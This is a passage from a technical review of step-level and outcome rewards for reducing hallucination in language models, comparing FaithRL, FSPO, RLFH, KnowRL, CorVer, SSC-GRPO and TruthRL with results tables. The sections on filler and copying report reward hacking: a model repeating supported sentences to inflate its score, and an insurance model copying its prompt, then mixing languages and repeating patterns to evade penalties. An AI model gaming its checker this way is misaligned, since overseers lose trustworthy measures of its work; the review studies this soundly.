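Nie and colleagues studied small reasoning models in open-book question answering, where the prompt includes the passage. Before training, they measured how often the models' answers and reasoning were faithful to the passage. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged this, ignoring transitional remarks such as "Wait, I need to think".

On questions about news articles, 67.4% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers were supported by the article, but only 6% of its reasoning chains had no unsupported sentences. Many of those unsupported sentences may have been irrelevant to the answer, so Nie and colleagues also looked for the sentences that the answer depended on. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the model's answer least predictable, then traced that sentence back to earlier ones in the same way. When only the sentences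 on these key paths were counted, 39.1% of chains had no unsupported sentences.

They then tried to show that such errors do harm even if the final answer is right. They gave GPT-5.2 the article and the faulty reasoning, and had it write five new questions designed to trigger the same mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on 59.5% of the resulting questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 48.8%. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers kept whichever of the five questions caused the most errors, and told GPT-5.2 to add distractors and make the correct path harder to find. They also had no comparison set of equally tricky questions built from sound reasoning, so the experiment does not show how many failures came from the original mistake.

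### How FaithRL cuts and resamples

In FaithRL, the model writes eight responses to a question. HHEM checks the reasoning in each one, and the program cuts a response at its first unsupported sentence. The model then writes a new ending from that point, and both versions go into the group. If a response has no unsupported sentence, the model writes another full response instead, so the group always has 16 responses.

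Comparing the two versions amounts to a step reward. Let $R$ be the reward for the original and $R'$ the reward for the revised version. Nie and colleagues divide the total as follows:

$$\text{shared opening: } \frac{R + R'}{2}, \qquad \text{old ending: } -\frac{R' - R}{2}, \qquad \text{new ending: } +\frac{R' - R}{2}$$

If the original answer was wrong (−1) and the revised one is right (+1), the opening gets 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending +1. Training therefore targets the part where the reasoning went wrong.

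If only the answer were rewarded, this comparison would not detect the false date in the Shelley example. Even if the new ending gave the right year, both versions would still name the right century and so get the same reward.

FaithRL therefore also rewards individual sentences. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1, with some penalties for repetition. If the answer is wrong, everything in the response gets −1. The program then subtracts the average reward per token in the group.

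FaithRL differs from FSPO in a major way in how it treats wrong answers. If the sentences in responses A to D are again of equal length, there is no resampling or penalty, and the final-answer tokens are ignored, the average is −0.17. A's false sentence therefore gets −0.83 and its true ones +1.17. C's true sentences also get −0.83, whereas FSPO gave them +0.29. FaithRL can thus discourage a sound step because of a later mistake.

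### Mixed results against GRPO

Nie and colleagues trained three small models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five sets of open-book questions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers that the passage supports, again according to Qwen3-32B. The second is accuracy, measured by word overlap between the model's answer and the reference (F1). Both are averages over the five sets.

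| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO on final answers | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL scored highest with all three models, but its lead over GRPO in answer faithfulness ranged from 2.5 points to nearly ten. GRPO beat FSPO by almost eight points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so adding step rewards to final-answer RL does not always make answers more faithful.

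The results were different for the two Qwen3 models. GRPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's answer faithfulness by more than eight points. FSPO avoided this drop but left faithfulness almost unchanged, and FaithRL improved on the untrained model by only 1.3 points.

GRPO rewarded right answers, so it is strange that it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model less accurate. Wordier answers might explain this. If the reference is "1851", the answer "She died in 1851" contains it and would count as fully supported, but the three extra words lower its F1 score to 0.4. Nie and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess.

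The FSPO row also may not represent the full method. Nie and colleagues describe FSPO as averaging its sentence scores into one score that does not penalise unfaithful steps, and they don't mention the sign flip. If they left the flip out, they tested the version that Li and Ng found to be weaker. They also changed FSPO's prompt to include the passage, for a fair comparison with their own method.

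FaithRL's gains depend heavily on resampling. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer faithfulness was 67.2%, one point above the untrained model and ten below the GRPO-trained model. Its accuracy was 54.3, well above both. The sentence rewards evidently helped the model find right answers but did little to make its answers more faithful. Nie and colleagues did not try resampling with a plain final-answer reward, so it is unclear how much the sentence rewards add to resampling.

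When the 1.5-billion-parameter model resampled the ending of a response, the new version earned a higher reward 83% of the time. The share of responses containing a faithfulness hallucination fell from 88% to 61%, so most of the new versions still had one.

The choice of checker mattered too. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM as the checker, FaithRL reduced answer faithfulness to 83.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 76.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, both clearly worse than before training. The method and models were otherwise the same, so an unsuitable checker can make a step reward increase hallucination instead of slightly reducing it.

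The benefits carried over weakly to tests without a passage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.6 on TruthfulQA before training, 39.7 after FaithRL, and slightly lower, 33.3, after GRPO. On HaluEval-QA, it scored 50.1 after FaithRL and 50.9 after GRPO, both about chance level.

### Did outcome rewards make the reasoning worse?

Nie and colleagues conclude that final-answer GRPO makes the reasoning more hallucinated but the answers more faithful. They tracked R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B during training on the news questions. Under GRPO, the share of supported answers rose, while the share of reasoning chains with no unsupported sentences fell. Both shares were higher under FaithRL than under GRPO.

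This agrees with what Atmakuru and Goyal found when they followed individual false statements through training, but the evidence here is more limited because it comes from one curve for one model on one set of questions. Only 6% of chains were clean before training, so that share could have fallen by at most about six points.

Shorter reasoning also scores better on this measure. If 5% of sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, a chain of ten sentences is clean about 60% of the time and a chain of thirty about 21%. During training, the model used an average of 1,027 tokens per sample with GRPO and 337 with FaithRL. Some of the difference in the share of clean chains may therefore come from length rather than a different error rate.

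The share of unsupported sentences is a better measure in this respect. These are the results on the news questions, before training and after FaithRL:

| Model | Sentences counted | When the answer is right | When the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | All | 21.0% → 7.5% | 40.6% → 13.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Key path | 19.3% → 5.0% | 35.8% → 10.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All | 8.3% → 5.4% | 19.7% → 11.5% |
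| Qwen3-1.7B | Key path | 7.0% → 4.9% | 18.8% → 9.8% |

FaithRL made the reasoning much more faithful, including the part that led to the answer. Qwen3-32B judged faithfulness, while the training reward came from HHEM, so the models were not simply trained to score well with the judge that produced these numbers. But Nie and colleagues give no corresponding figures for GRPO or FSPO. Their results show that this combination of step rewards and resampling reduces unsupported reasoning compared with no further training, but not how large the difference from final-answer RL is.

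Nie and colleagues also tested the trained models on the adversarial questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful 40.5% of the time before training, 44.5% after FSPO, 52.9% after GRPO and 65.5% after FaithRL. GRPO made the model more resistant to the questions, although Nie and colleagues present this result as evidence of GRPO's severe consequences. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions around the untrained model's mistakes, so they might not have exposed any new weaknesses that GRPO introduced.

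### Filler and repetition

Because FSPO averages over sentences, a model can raise its reward by adding sentences that contribute nothing, including ones the text fully supports. Response D has one contradicted sentence and two neutral ones, and its reward is −0.33. If the model adds seven more neutral sentences, such as "Wait" or "Let me think", the reward rises to −0.10, although the contradicted sentence is still there. Response A could raise its reward from 1.33 to 1.67 by restating its true sentence three times.

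Neutral filler would lower the reward of a flawless response, so it increases the reward mainly when the reasoning contains errors. Li and Ng found that FSPO and GRPO produced responses of similar length, which suggests that padding did not become excessive. They did not measure how much of the text was filler.

Nie and colleagues saw this kind of gaming while training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One question asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model worked out early on that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, then repeated this in slightly different words for most of a page, often adding that the information "aligns" with the supplied text. It mentioned Lam's date of birth and gave Colpi's dates of birth and death as the period when he was "active". Almost every sentence would have earned a point for being supported,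 but the model never compared the two birth dates.

FaithRL counters this by penalizing redundancy. For each supported sentence, a separate model finds the most similar earlier sentence in the reasoning. If the similarity is above 0.9, the program deducts 0.2 from the sentence's reward, then 0.4 for the next sentence that repeats the same point, and so on until the reward reaches zero. FaithRL also penalizes responses that contain too many repeated word sequences.

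Both penalties helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the redundancy penalty lowered answer faithfulness by 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2, while removing the simpler penalty for repeated wording lowered them by 5.7 and 7.6 points. Some gaming continued despite the penalties, with the redundancy check triggering at a rate of 15.5% during training of this model and around 10% for the other two.

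### Copying the source

A model rewarded for writing what a text supports can do so most reliably by copying the text. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, which used HHEM scores as a reward for avoiding unsupported content while building INS-S1, a family of insurance models. The reward appears to have scored whole responses, so this example shows gaming of the checker but doesn't test process supervision.

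The model began to copy text from its prompt verbatim. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping word sequences, the model avoided the overlap by mixing Chinese and English. When they required a consistent language, its sentences began to follow repetitive patterns. A fourth version of the reward also penalised those patterns. Zhu and colleagues report no further workaround after that, but they don't say how often each behaviour occurred or how much of it remained.

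FSPO's original setup prevents this form of copying because the model never receives the passages. FaithRL is more vulnerable because its penalties compare a sentence only with the model's own earlier sentences, so the model can copy a new part of the passage without penalty. This risk is limited because FaithRL gives points for supported sentences only if the final answer is right, and copying alone won't answer a question that requires comparing two dates.

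HHEM flagged hallucinations in 0.6% of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter INS-S1, compared with 2.8% for its base model, Qwen3-32B. HHEM also supplied the training reward, so this comparison may overstate the improvement. INS-S1 had also gone through supervised training on faithful answers and refusals. In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, that kind of supervised data alone raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4, so the HHEM reward may account for only part of INS-S1's improvement.

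Zhu and colleagues also ran a double-blind comparison of the 235-billion-parameter INS-S1 and a general model of the same size on real insurance queries. Both had extra fine-tuning for the task. INS-S1's factuality rate was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for the general model. This improvement is smaller than the one on HHEM, and it reflects all of INS-S1's training.

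## Rewarding steps when the model must recall the facts

FSPO's training questions came with Wikipedia passages that its checker could use, but most factual questions don't come with a source text. To score "She died in 1871" in an answer about Mary Shelley, a trainer must first find a text that gives her dates, and then find a text to check every other sentence the model writes in training.

The model may also not have learned the fact. A reward can strengthen its recall of a date it has partly learned, or teach it to omit the date, hedge or decline to answer. False statements can therefore become rarer because the model recalls facts better or because it is more cautious. Counting correct statements and refusals helps to distinguish the two.

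Four recent methods differ mainly in how much evidence they use. RLFH and KnowRL look up documents, CorVer counts how often words occur together in Wikipedia, and SSC-GRPO only compares the model's responses with one another.

### RLFH: a reward for each statement

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) proposed RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), in which the model being trained evaluates its own responses. The model splits each response into sentences and each sentence into short factual statements. It then checks each statement against retrieved Wikipedia passages, gives it one of five verdicts, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5.

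For Llama 3.1 8B, RLFH converts the verdicts to scores of +0.2 (correct), +0.1 (correct but hedged), −1.8 (the passages don't settle it), −2.0 (wrong but hedged) and −2.2 (wrong). It multiplies each score by a weight that depends on the informativeness rating, and assigns the result to the last token of the statement. Each sentence also gets a bonus for being informative, which grows more slowly as the number of statements in the sentence increases.

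Suppose a sentence makes one statement, rated 4 for informativeness, which has a weight of 1. If the statement is correct with probability $p$ and the passages settle the matter, its expected reward is

$$0.2p - 2.2(1-p) + 1.2\log 2 \approx 2.4p - 1.37$$

Making the statement therefore raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above 0.57. With the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is 0.40. In Wu and colleagues' scheme it was 0.2, so RLFH gives the model a stronger incentive to leave out doubtful claims.

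The scheme penalizes Llama for true statements that Wikipedia doesn't cover, because it treats unsettled statements almost as harshly as false ones. It may also do little to encourage hedging. The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, has only three labels, "correct", "vague" and "wrong", and its example labels a statement containing "likely" as simply correct.

Wen and colleagues trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested on other HotpotQA questions, a second question set, and requests for biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the claims. They also tried giving the same feedback as one reward per sentence or one per response. Precision in this table is the average over the three test sets.

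| Reward given to | Qwen2.5-7B: precision | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / false claims per biography | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 63.8% | 20.9 / 23.1 | 63.9% | 17.6 / 12.5 |
| Whole response | 65.1% | 20.2 / 20.0 | 64.7% | 15.9 / 9.3 |
| Each sentence | 65.5% | 19.7 / 18.4 | 66.9% | 17.1 / 10.8 |
| Each statement | 66.8% | 17.5 / 15.5 | 68.6% | 17.3 / 11.0 |

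The last three rows use the same judging method, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the unit of reward. Finer rewards gave higher precision with both models. The whole-response reward produced 1.3 of Qwen's 3.0 points of improvement, but only 0.8 of Llama's 4.7.

Higher precision did not always mean fewer false claims. On all three test sets, Llama made the fewest false claims after training with the whole-response reward, but also the fewest true ones. The finer rewards mainly helped it keep true claims. Qwen made the fewest false claims with a reward for each statement, but it answered less often, responding to 59% of the biography requests compared with 73% before training.

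Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that marks its own work could approve its own errors. The retrieved passages reduce this risk, and in their tests self-marking gave average precision at least as high as using a fixed model as the judge. Llama reached 68.6% when it marked its own work and 66.3% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite as the judge.

### KnowRL: fact-checked reasoning, one reward

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied fact-checking to models that reason at length before they answer. They matched each training question with Wikipedia text about the people, places and things it mentions. During training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the reasoning into short facts and checks each against that text. The reward for a response is

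$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts}}$$

The format term is +1 or −1. The answer term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO then turns the sum into one advantage for the whole response, so KnowRL checks individual steps but does not reward them individually.

A refusal earns 1 from the answer term, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p - 1$ on average. If the reasoning is equally well supported either way, refusing therefore earns more on average whenever $p$ is below two-thirds.

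Ren and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training with KnowRL cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got five questions right both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from refusing more often. A 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better. Its number of correct answers rose from about 11 to 16, and its share of wrong answers fell from 83.0% to 68.3%.

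It is sensible for a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer. Ren and colleagues say that supervising the reasoning teaches the model where its knowledge ends, but their own comparison of rewards for the 7-billion-parameter model gives this little support. ChineseSimpleQA is a similar test in Chinese.

| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong / refused | ChineseSimpleQA: wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
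| No RL | 78.0% / 20.3% | 68.3% / 25.7% |
| Format | 74.0% / 24.0% | 74.3% / 20.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% / 17.3% | 75.3% / 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% / 37.3% | 41.0% / 55.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% / 40.7% | 58.3% / 35.0% |
| All three, with refusals worth −1 | 78.7% / 20.3% | 84.3% / 8.7% |

Adding the facts term to the format and answer terms lowered the share of wrong answers by three percentage points on SimpleQA, or nine questions, but raised it by 17 points on the Chinese test. Without the answer term, the facts term increased wrong answers on both tests, possibly because reasoning with no facts scores zero on this term. A model that immediately says it doesn't know would then score lower than one that recites some true background and guesses. When refusals carried the same penalty as wrong answers, the improvement on SimpleQA disappeared.

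### CorVer: counting words in Wikipedia

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CorVer, which replaces the judge with a score based on how often a sentence's subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia. A small extraction model finds the first usable subject and object. A program then ignores the relation between them and counts the places where their main words all occur within a limited distance.

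| Count | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |
| No usable pair or count | 0 |

The idea is that a made-up association will seldom appear in Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues checked this on 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B, sampled by count. Five of the researchers split the sentences between them and used web searches to help judge whether each was true. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The count is therefore informative but noisy, and a reward based on it penalises a true sentence in about a quarter of the zero-count cases and rewards a false one in about a fifth of the high-count cases.

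CorVer misses some errors. It gave −0.2 to a sentence that named an invented governor of Pennsylvania, because the count was zero. But another sentence in the same response said the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres for the 1975 Stanley Cup in game five on 19 May, and it earned +0.1 because the count covered only "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres". The Flyers won in game six on 27 May. Since CorVer ignores the relation between the two terms, "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and "Mary Shelley never read *Frankenstein*" would probably score the same. The false sentence "She died in 1871" would score zero because CorVer doesn't accept a pronoun as a subject.

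CorVer adds these scores to rewards for the format and the final answer. A right answer gets +2, and a wrong answer, an empty answer or a refusal gets −1. Every token receives the total for the response plus the score of its own sentence. CorVer then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation of the responses' averages.

This division makes the influence of the sentence scores depend on the rest of the group. Suppose response A has three sentences that score +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, and every sentence in the other responses scores +0.1. If A and B are right and C and D are wrong, A's low-scoring sentence gets an advantage of about +0.8 and its other sentences get +1.0, so training still reinforces the low-scoring sentence. If the group consists only of A and B, both right, that sentence gets −5 and the others get +1. The sentence scores have the most influence when all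 the answers are right or all are wrong, which is when final-answer RL gives no training signal.

### What CorVer's sentence scores add

Fan and colleagues tested CorVer on six models and five sets of closed-book questions, and accuracy rose in all 30 cases. The average gain per model ranged from 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points. But these gains are relative to models that had no further training, so they don't measure how much CorVer improves on ordinary final-answer RL.

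For Llama 3.2 3B they also ran the direct test of process against outcome reward, by removing the sentence scores and keeping everything else.

| Reward for Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 57.8% | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| Final answer and format | 59.6% | 40.5% | 32.6% |
| Plus sentence scores, averaged over the response | 63.5% | 41.7% | 35.5% |
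| Plus sentence scores, each on its own sentence (CorVer) | 66.2% | 46.8% | 37.7% |

Final-answer RL accounts for about 2.2 points of the total gain. Adding the average of the sentence scores contributes another 2.9 points, and attaching each score to its own sentence adds a further 2.2. As with Mask-DPO, checking the sentences helped somewhat more than applying the results sentence by sentence.

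Fan and colleagues trained each version only once, and another of their experiments suggests that results may vary a lot between runs. In that experiment, they added a check on the relation that could lower a high-count sentence's score from +0.1 to −0.05. This small change reduced TriviaQA accuracy from 66.2% to 61.3%, nearly three-quarters of the loss from removing the sentence scores altogether. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or a good part of these differences is due to chance.

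The accuracy figures also don't measure how often the model hallucinates. Both the training reward and the tests score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model can gain accuracy by guessing where it used to abstain. For example, if a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 50 wrong and refuses 20, its accuracy is 30%. If training makes it answer all 100 and it gets 37 right, its accuracy rises by seven points, but its wrong answers increase from 50 to 63.

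A little evidence suggests that this account is incomplete. Fan and colleagues had another model judge Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions. Untruthful answers fell from 56 before training to 45 after CorVer. Truthful but uninformative answers, a category that would include many refusals, fell from 10 to one. The model became both more truthful and less evasive in this small sample.

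The evidence on its reasoning is weaker. Fan and colleagues found that the same model's claim precision on 1,000 HotpotQA questions rose only from 83.73% to 84.98%. The model made more claims after training, with supported claims rising from 1,292 to 1,443 and unsupported ones from 251 to 255. A difference of 1.25 points in samples of this size could easily be due to chance. They did not report precision for the version without sentence scores, so even a reliable gain would not show that process supervision had caused it.

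### Which models gained most

The largest models gained the most. Fan and colleagues suggest that a stronger model makes better use of noisy sentence scores because it has more correct knowledge to select from.

| Model | Average accuracy before training | Gain from CorVer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3% | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.4% | +5.3 |
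| OLMo 2 13B | 34.5% | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | +11.3 |

But size is not the same as prior knowledge, and the table doesn't clearly support the explanation about knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B started with the highest accuracy and gained less than the smaller Llama. Qwen3-14B started slightly below Qwen3-8B, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. Qwen3-14B may have stored more facts than its answers showed, so part of its large gain could come from learning to answer directly in the right format. Fan and colleagues ran the version without sentence scores only on the smallest model, so nobody knows whether process supervision itself helps large models more.

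The results by topic fit somewhat better with the idea that recall improved. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the average gain was 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 for the least popular. Training data usually contains more about famous subjects, so models have more knowledge of them for a reward to bring out. However, the counts also favour famous subjects, because well-known names occur together more often.

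### SSC-GRPO: errors about things the model knows

If a model already knows a fact, an error about it may be detectable without an outside source. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for such errors in 2,500 responses by Qwen3-4B-Instruct to mathematics problems. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the first harmful mistake. If that mistake was a factual error rather than a conflict with the problem or an earlier step, the larger model rewrote the point as a separate question, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct then answered on its own.

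The model answered 66.3% of the problems correctly. In 22.8% of all cases it made a factual error but got the separate question right, and in 3.8% it got both wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the failures came from context interfering with knowledge the model had.

The "facts" here are mostly mathematical, such as the derivative of a polynomial or the sum of a list of numbers, so many of these failures are reasoning errors and are weak evidence about how well the model recalls facts such as birthdays. Asking the question separately also gives the model a second try, and an error it makes one time in ten would usually disappear even if the context stayed the same. Context does matter, though. When Hu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%.

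Their remedy, step-level self-consistency GRPO (SSC-GRPO), has the model write eight responses to each problem. For each step, the model judges whether each of the other responses supports it (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Responses with a right final answer have four times the weight of the others. The consistency score $c_k$ of step $k$ is the weighted sum, and it adjusts the response's ordinary GRPO advantage $A$:

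$$A_k = A \cdot \text{clip}\left(1 + 0.05\,\text{sgn}(A)\,\frac{c_k - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the steps of that response. A step one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage 5% higher if $A$ is positive and 5% less negative if $A$ is negative. The adjustment is capped at 20%, so it can't change the advantage's sign. In the Shelley example, the right final answer gives the response an advantage of +1. If the other responses contradict 1871 and support the other two sentences equally, the false date still gets an advantage of about +0.93, whereas FSPO would have made it negative.

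Agreement is also a poor test of truth when most of the responses repeat the same misconception, because the steps that contain it still score well. The model can also misjudge agreement. About a quarter of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reported were mistaken when checked against GPT-4.1's judgments.

Hu and colleagues trained three small models and compared SSC-GRPO with GRPO on final answers:

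| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.6 → 21.2 | 51.1 → 52.4 | 9.7 → 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 54.5 → 55.3 | 69.8 → 71.1 | 17.8 → 19.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 → 42.8 | 69.8 → 71.4 | 23.8 → 24.3 |

Every comparison shows a gain, but the gains are small, from 0.6 to 2.6 points, which fits such a slight adjustment. Hu and colleagues also repeated their error analysis after training. Errors on known facts had fallen from 22.8% to 16.9% of responses, while errors from missing knowledge barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.2%. This is consistent with the method's aim, but the comparison is with the untrained model. Ordinary GRPO also improves mathematical accuracy and might have removed many of the same errors.

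### What the checking costs

Rewarding individual sentences requires many checks. Fan and colleagues give the example of 100 training updates, each with three questions and 16 responses per question. At five sentences per response, that makes 24,000 checks. Using a count from an indexed copy of Wikipedia for each check takes much less compute than asking a language model.

A complete training run on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, took 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer, about 10 hours with FSPO, about 16 with KnowRL and about 19 with RLFH, averaged over Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. CorVer was also more accurate on average than the other three methods, though KnowRL's accuracy suffered from the refusals it is designed to encourage. Of those three, only FSPO improved both models.

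The ratios, from 5.5 to 10.4, compare whole training set-ups, so they don't isolate how much checking adds. RLFH's algorithm, PPO, went over each batch of responses four times and trained an additional network. Fan and colleagues also used a remote model with 180 billion parameters as RLFH's judge, whereas the original method saves money by having the model judge itself. Wen and colleagues report that their runs took less than an hour and a half on 16 processors, or at most about 24 processor-hours.

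Fan and colleagues don't report a training time for GRPO without sentence scores, so the extra training time that CorVer's process supervision needs over final-answer RL is unknown. Hu and colleagues measured the extra time for SSC-GRPO. One training step took 65 seconds instead of 44 with Qwen3-4B-Base, and 92 instead of 65 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, increases of about 48% and 42%.

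## Rewards on whole answers that penalise false claims or allow abstention

KnowRL's gains on SimpleQA disappeared when refusals were penalised as heavily as wrong answers. This suggests another explanation for many of the results so far: models may hallucinate less because the reward checks for truth or makes abstention worthwhile, whether it scores whole answers or parts of them. If so, a developer could keep a single reward per response and change what it measures, as several recent methods do.

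### Zero for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right final answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only if $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, is above one half. The baseline gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. After GRPO normalises the rewards, this baseline is the same as ordinary final-answer RL, where guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

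In the earlier example of eight answers to a birthday question, six were abstentions, one was a wrong date and one was a lucky guess. Final-answer RL penalised the abstentions as much as the wrong date. Under TruthRL, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2, the wrong date −2 and the abstentions 0. If one of the abstentions had been a second wrong date, the other five would each get +0.21.

GRPO therefore encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and discourages it when right answers are in the majority. Wei and colleagues write that GRPO penalises abstention in any group with at least one right answer, but their formula doesn't imply this.

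### Fewer wrong answers, fewer right ones

They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on it and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. Another model compared each answer with a reference. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as percentages of questions:

| Training | With documents: right / wrong / abstained | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained |
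|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| RLHF | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5 | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 |
| Final-answer RL | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

In the original abstract, Wei and colleagues reported 28.9% less hallucination than ordinary RL. This is a drop of 28.9 percentage points, from 47.7% to 18.8% with documents, or about 61% in relative terms. Correct answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 36.8%.

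The model trained with TruthRL was selective about when to abstain. If the model trained with final-answer RL had abstained on a random 36.8% of questions, it would have got about 33% right and 30% wrong. But TruthRL did not improve the model's recall. Without documents, the model gave slightly fewer right answers than before training, so the whole reduction in wrong answers came from abstaining.

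The RLHF row matters because few studies include one. The share of wrong answers differs between RLHF and TruthRL by about 31 percentage points with documents and 37 without. Both methods give one reward to a whole response, so rewarding smaller units can't explain the gap, though other details of the training may differ.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If an abstention earns $a$, answering pays when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried several values, with these results on CRAG with documents:

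| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if $p$ is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (final-answer RL) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model behaved as the formula predicts. Going from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by fewer than four. Going on to +0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

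The conclusion that an abstention reward of 0 gives the best balance is based on subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is the same as the average TruthRL reward. If a user values an abstention at half a right answer, a reward of +0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best threshold for abstaining depends on how harmful errors are, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* proposes training a model to abstain according to a risk threshold that the user sets.

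Even a reward this simple needs a good checker. When a rule-based program replaced the grading model during training, the model trained with TruthRL got no CRAG questions right and abstained on about 96%. The program may have rejected correct answers in unexpected wording and so seldom rewarded the model for answering.

### A reward for reasoning on top

TruthRL would still reinforce "She died in 1871" in the Shelley example, because the final answer is right. Wei and colleagues tested whether also rewarding the reasoning would help. A judge model gave the reasoning a 1 if it provided precise and relevant information for answering the question and a 0 if it did not. They combined this score, $r_{\text{reason}}$, with the outcome reward, $r$, in three ways. CRAG results with Llama 3.1 8B were:

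| Reward | Right | Wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ only (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| $r\,(1 + r_{\text{reason}})$ | 56.4% | 19.4% | 54.7% |
| $r + 0.5\,r_{\text{reason}}$ | 55.2% | 19.1% | 59.1% |
| $r \cdot r_{\text{reason}}$ if the answer is right, otherwise $r$ | 54.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |

None of the combinations changed the share of wrong answers by more than 0.3 points, and two of them lowered the reasoning score. The first formula may partly explain these results, because it doubles the penalty for a wrong answer if the reasoning was good.

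This is only weak evidence against process supervision, because the judge gave the reasoning a single overall score and was instructed to assess its usefulness rather than the truth of each sentence. A sentence such as "She died in 1871" is precise and relevant, so it could pass even if it were false. The experiment does show that adding some reward for reasoning is not enough to reduce wrong answers.

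### Scoring the claims in a long answer

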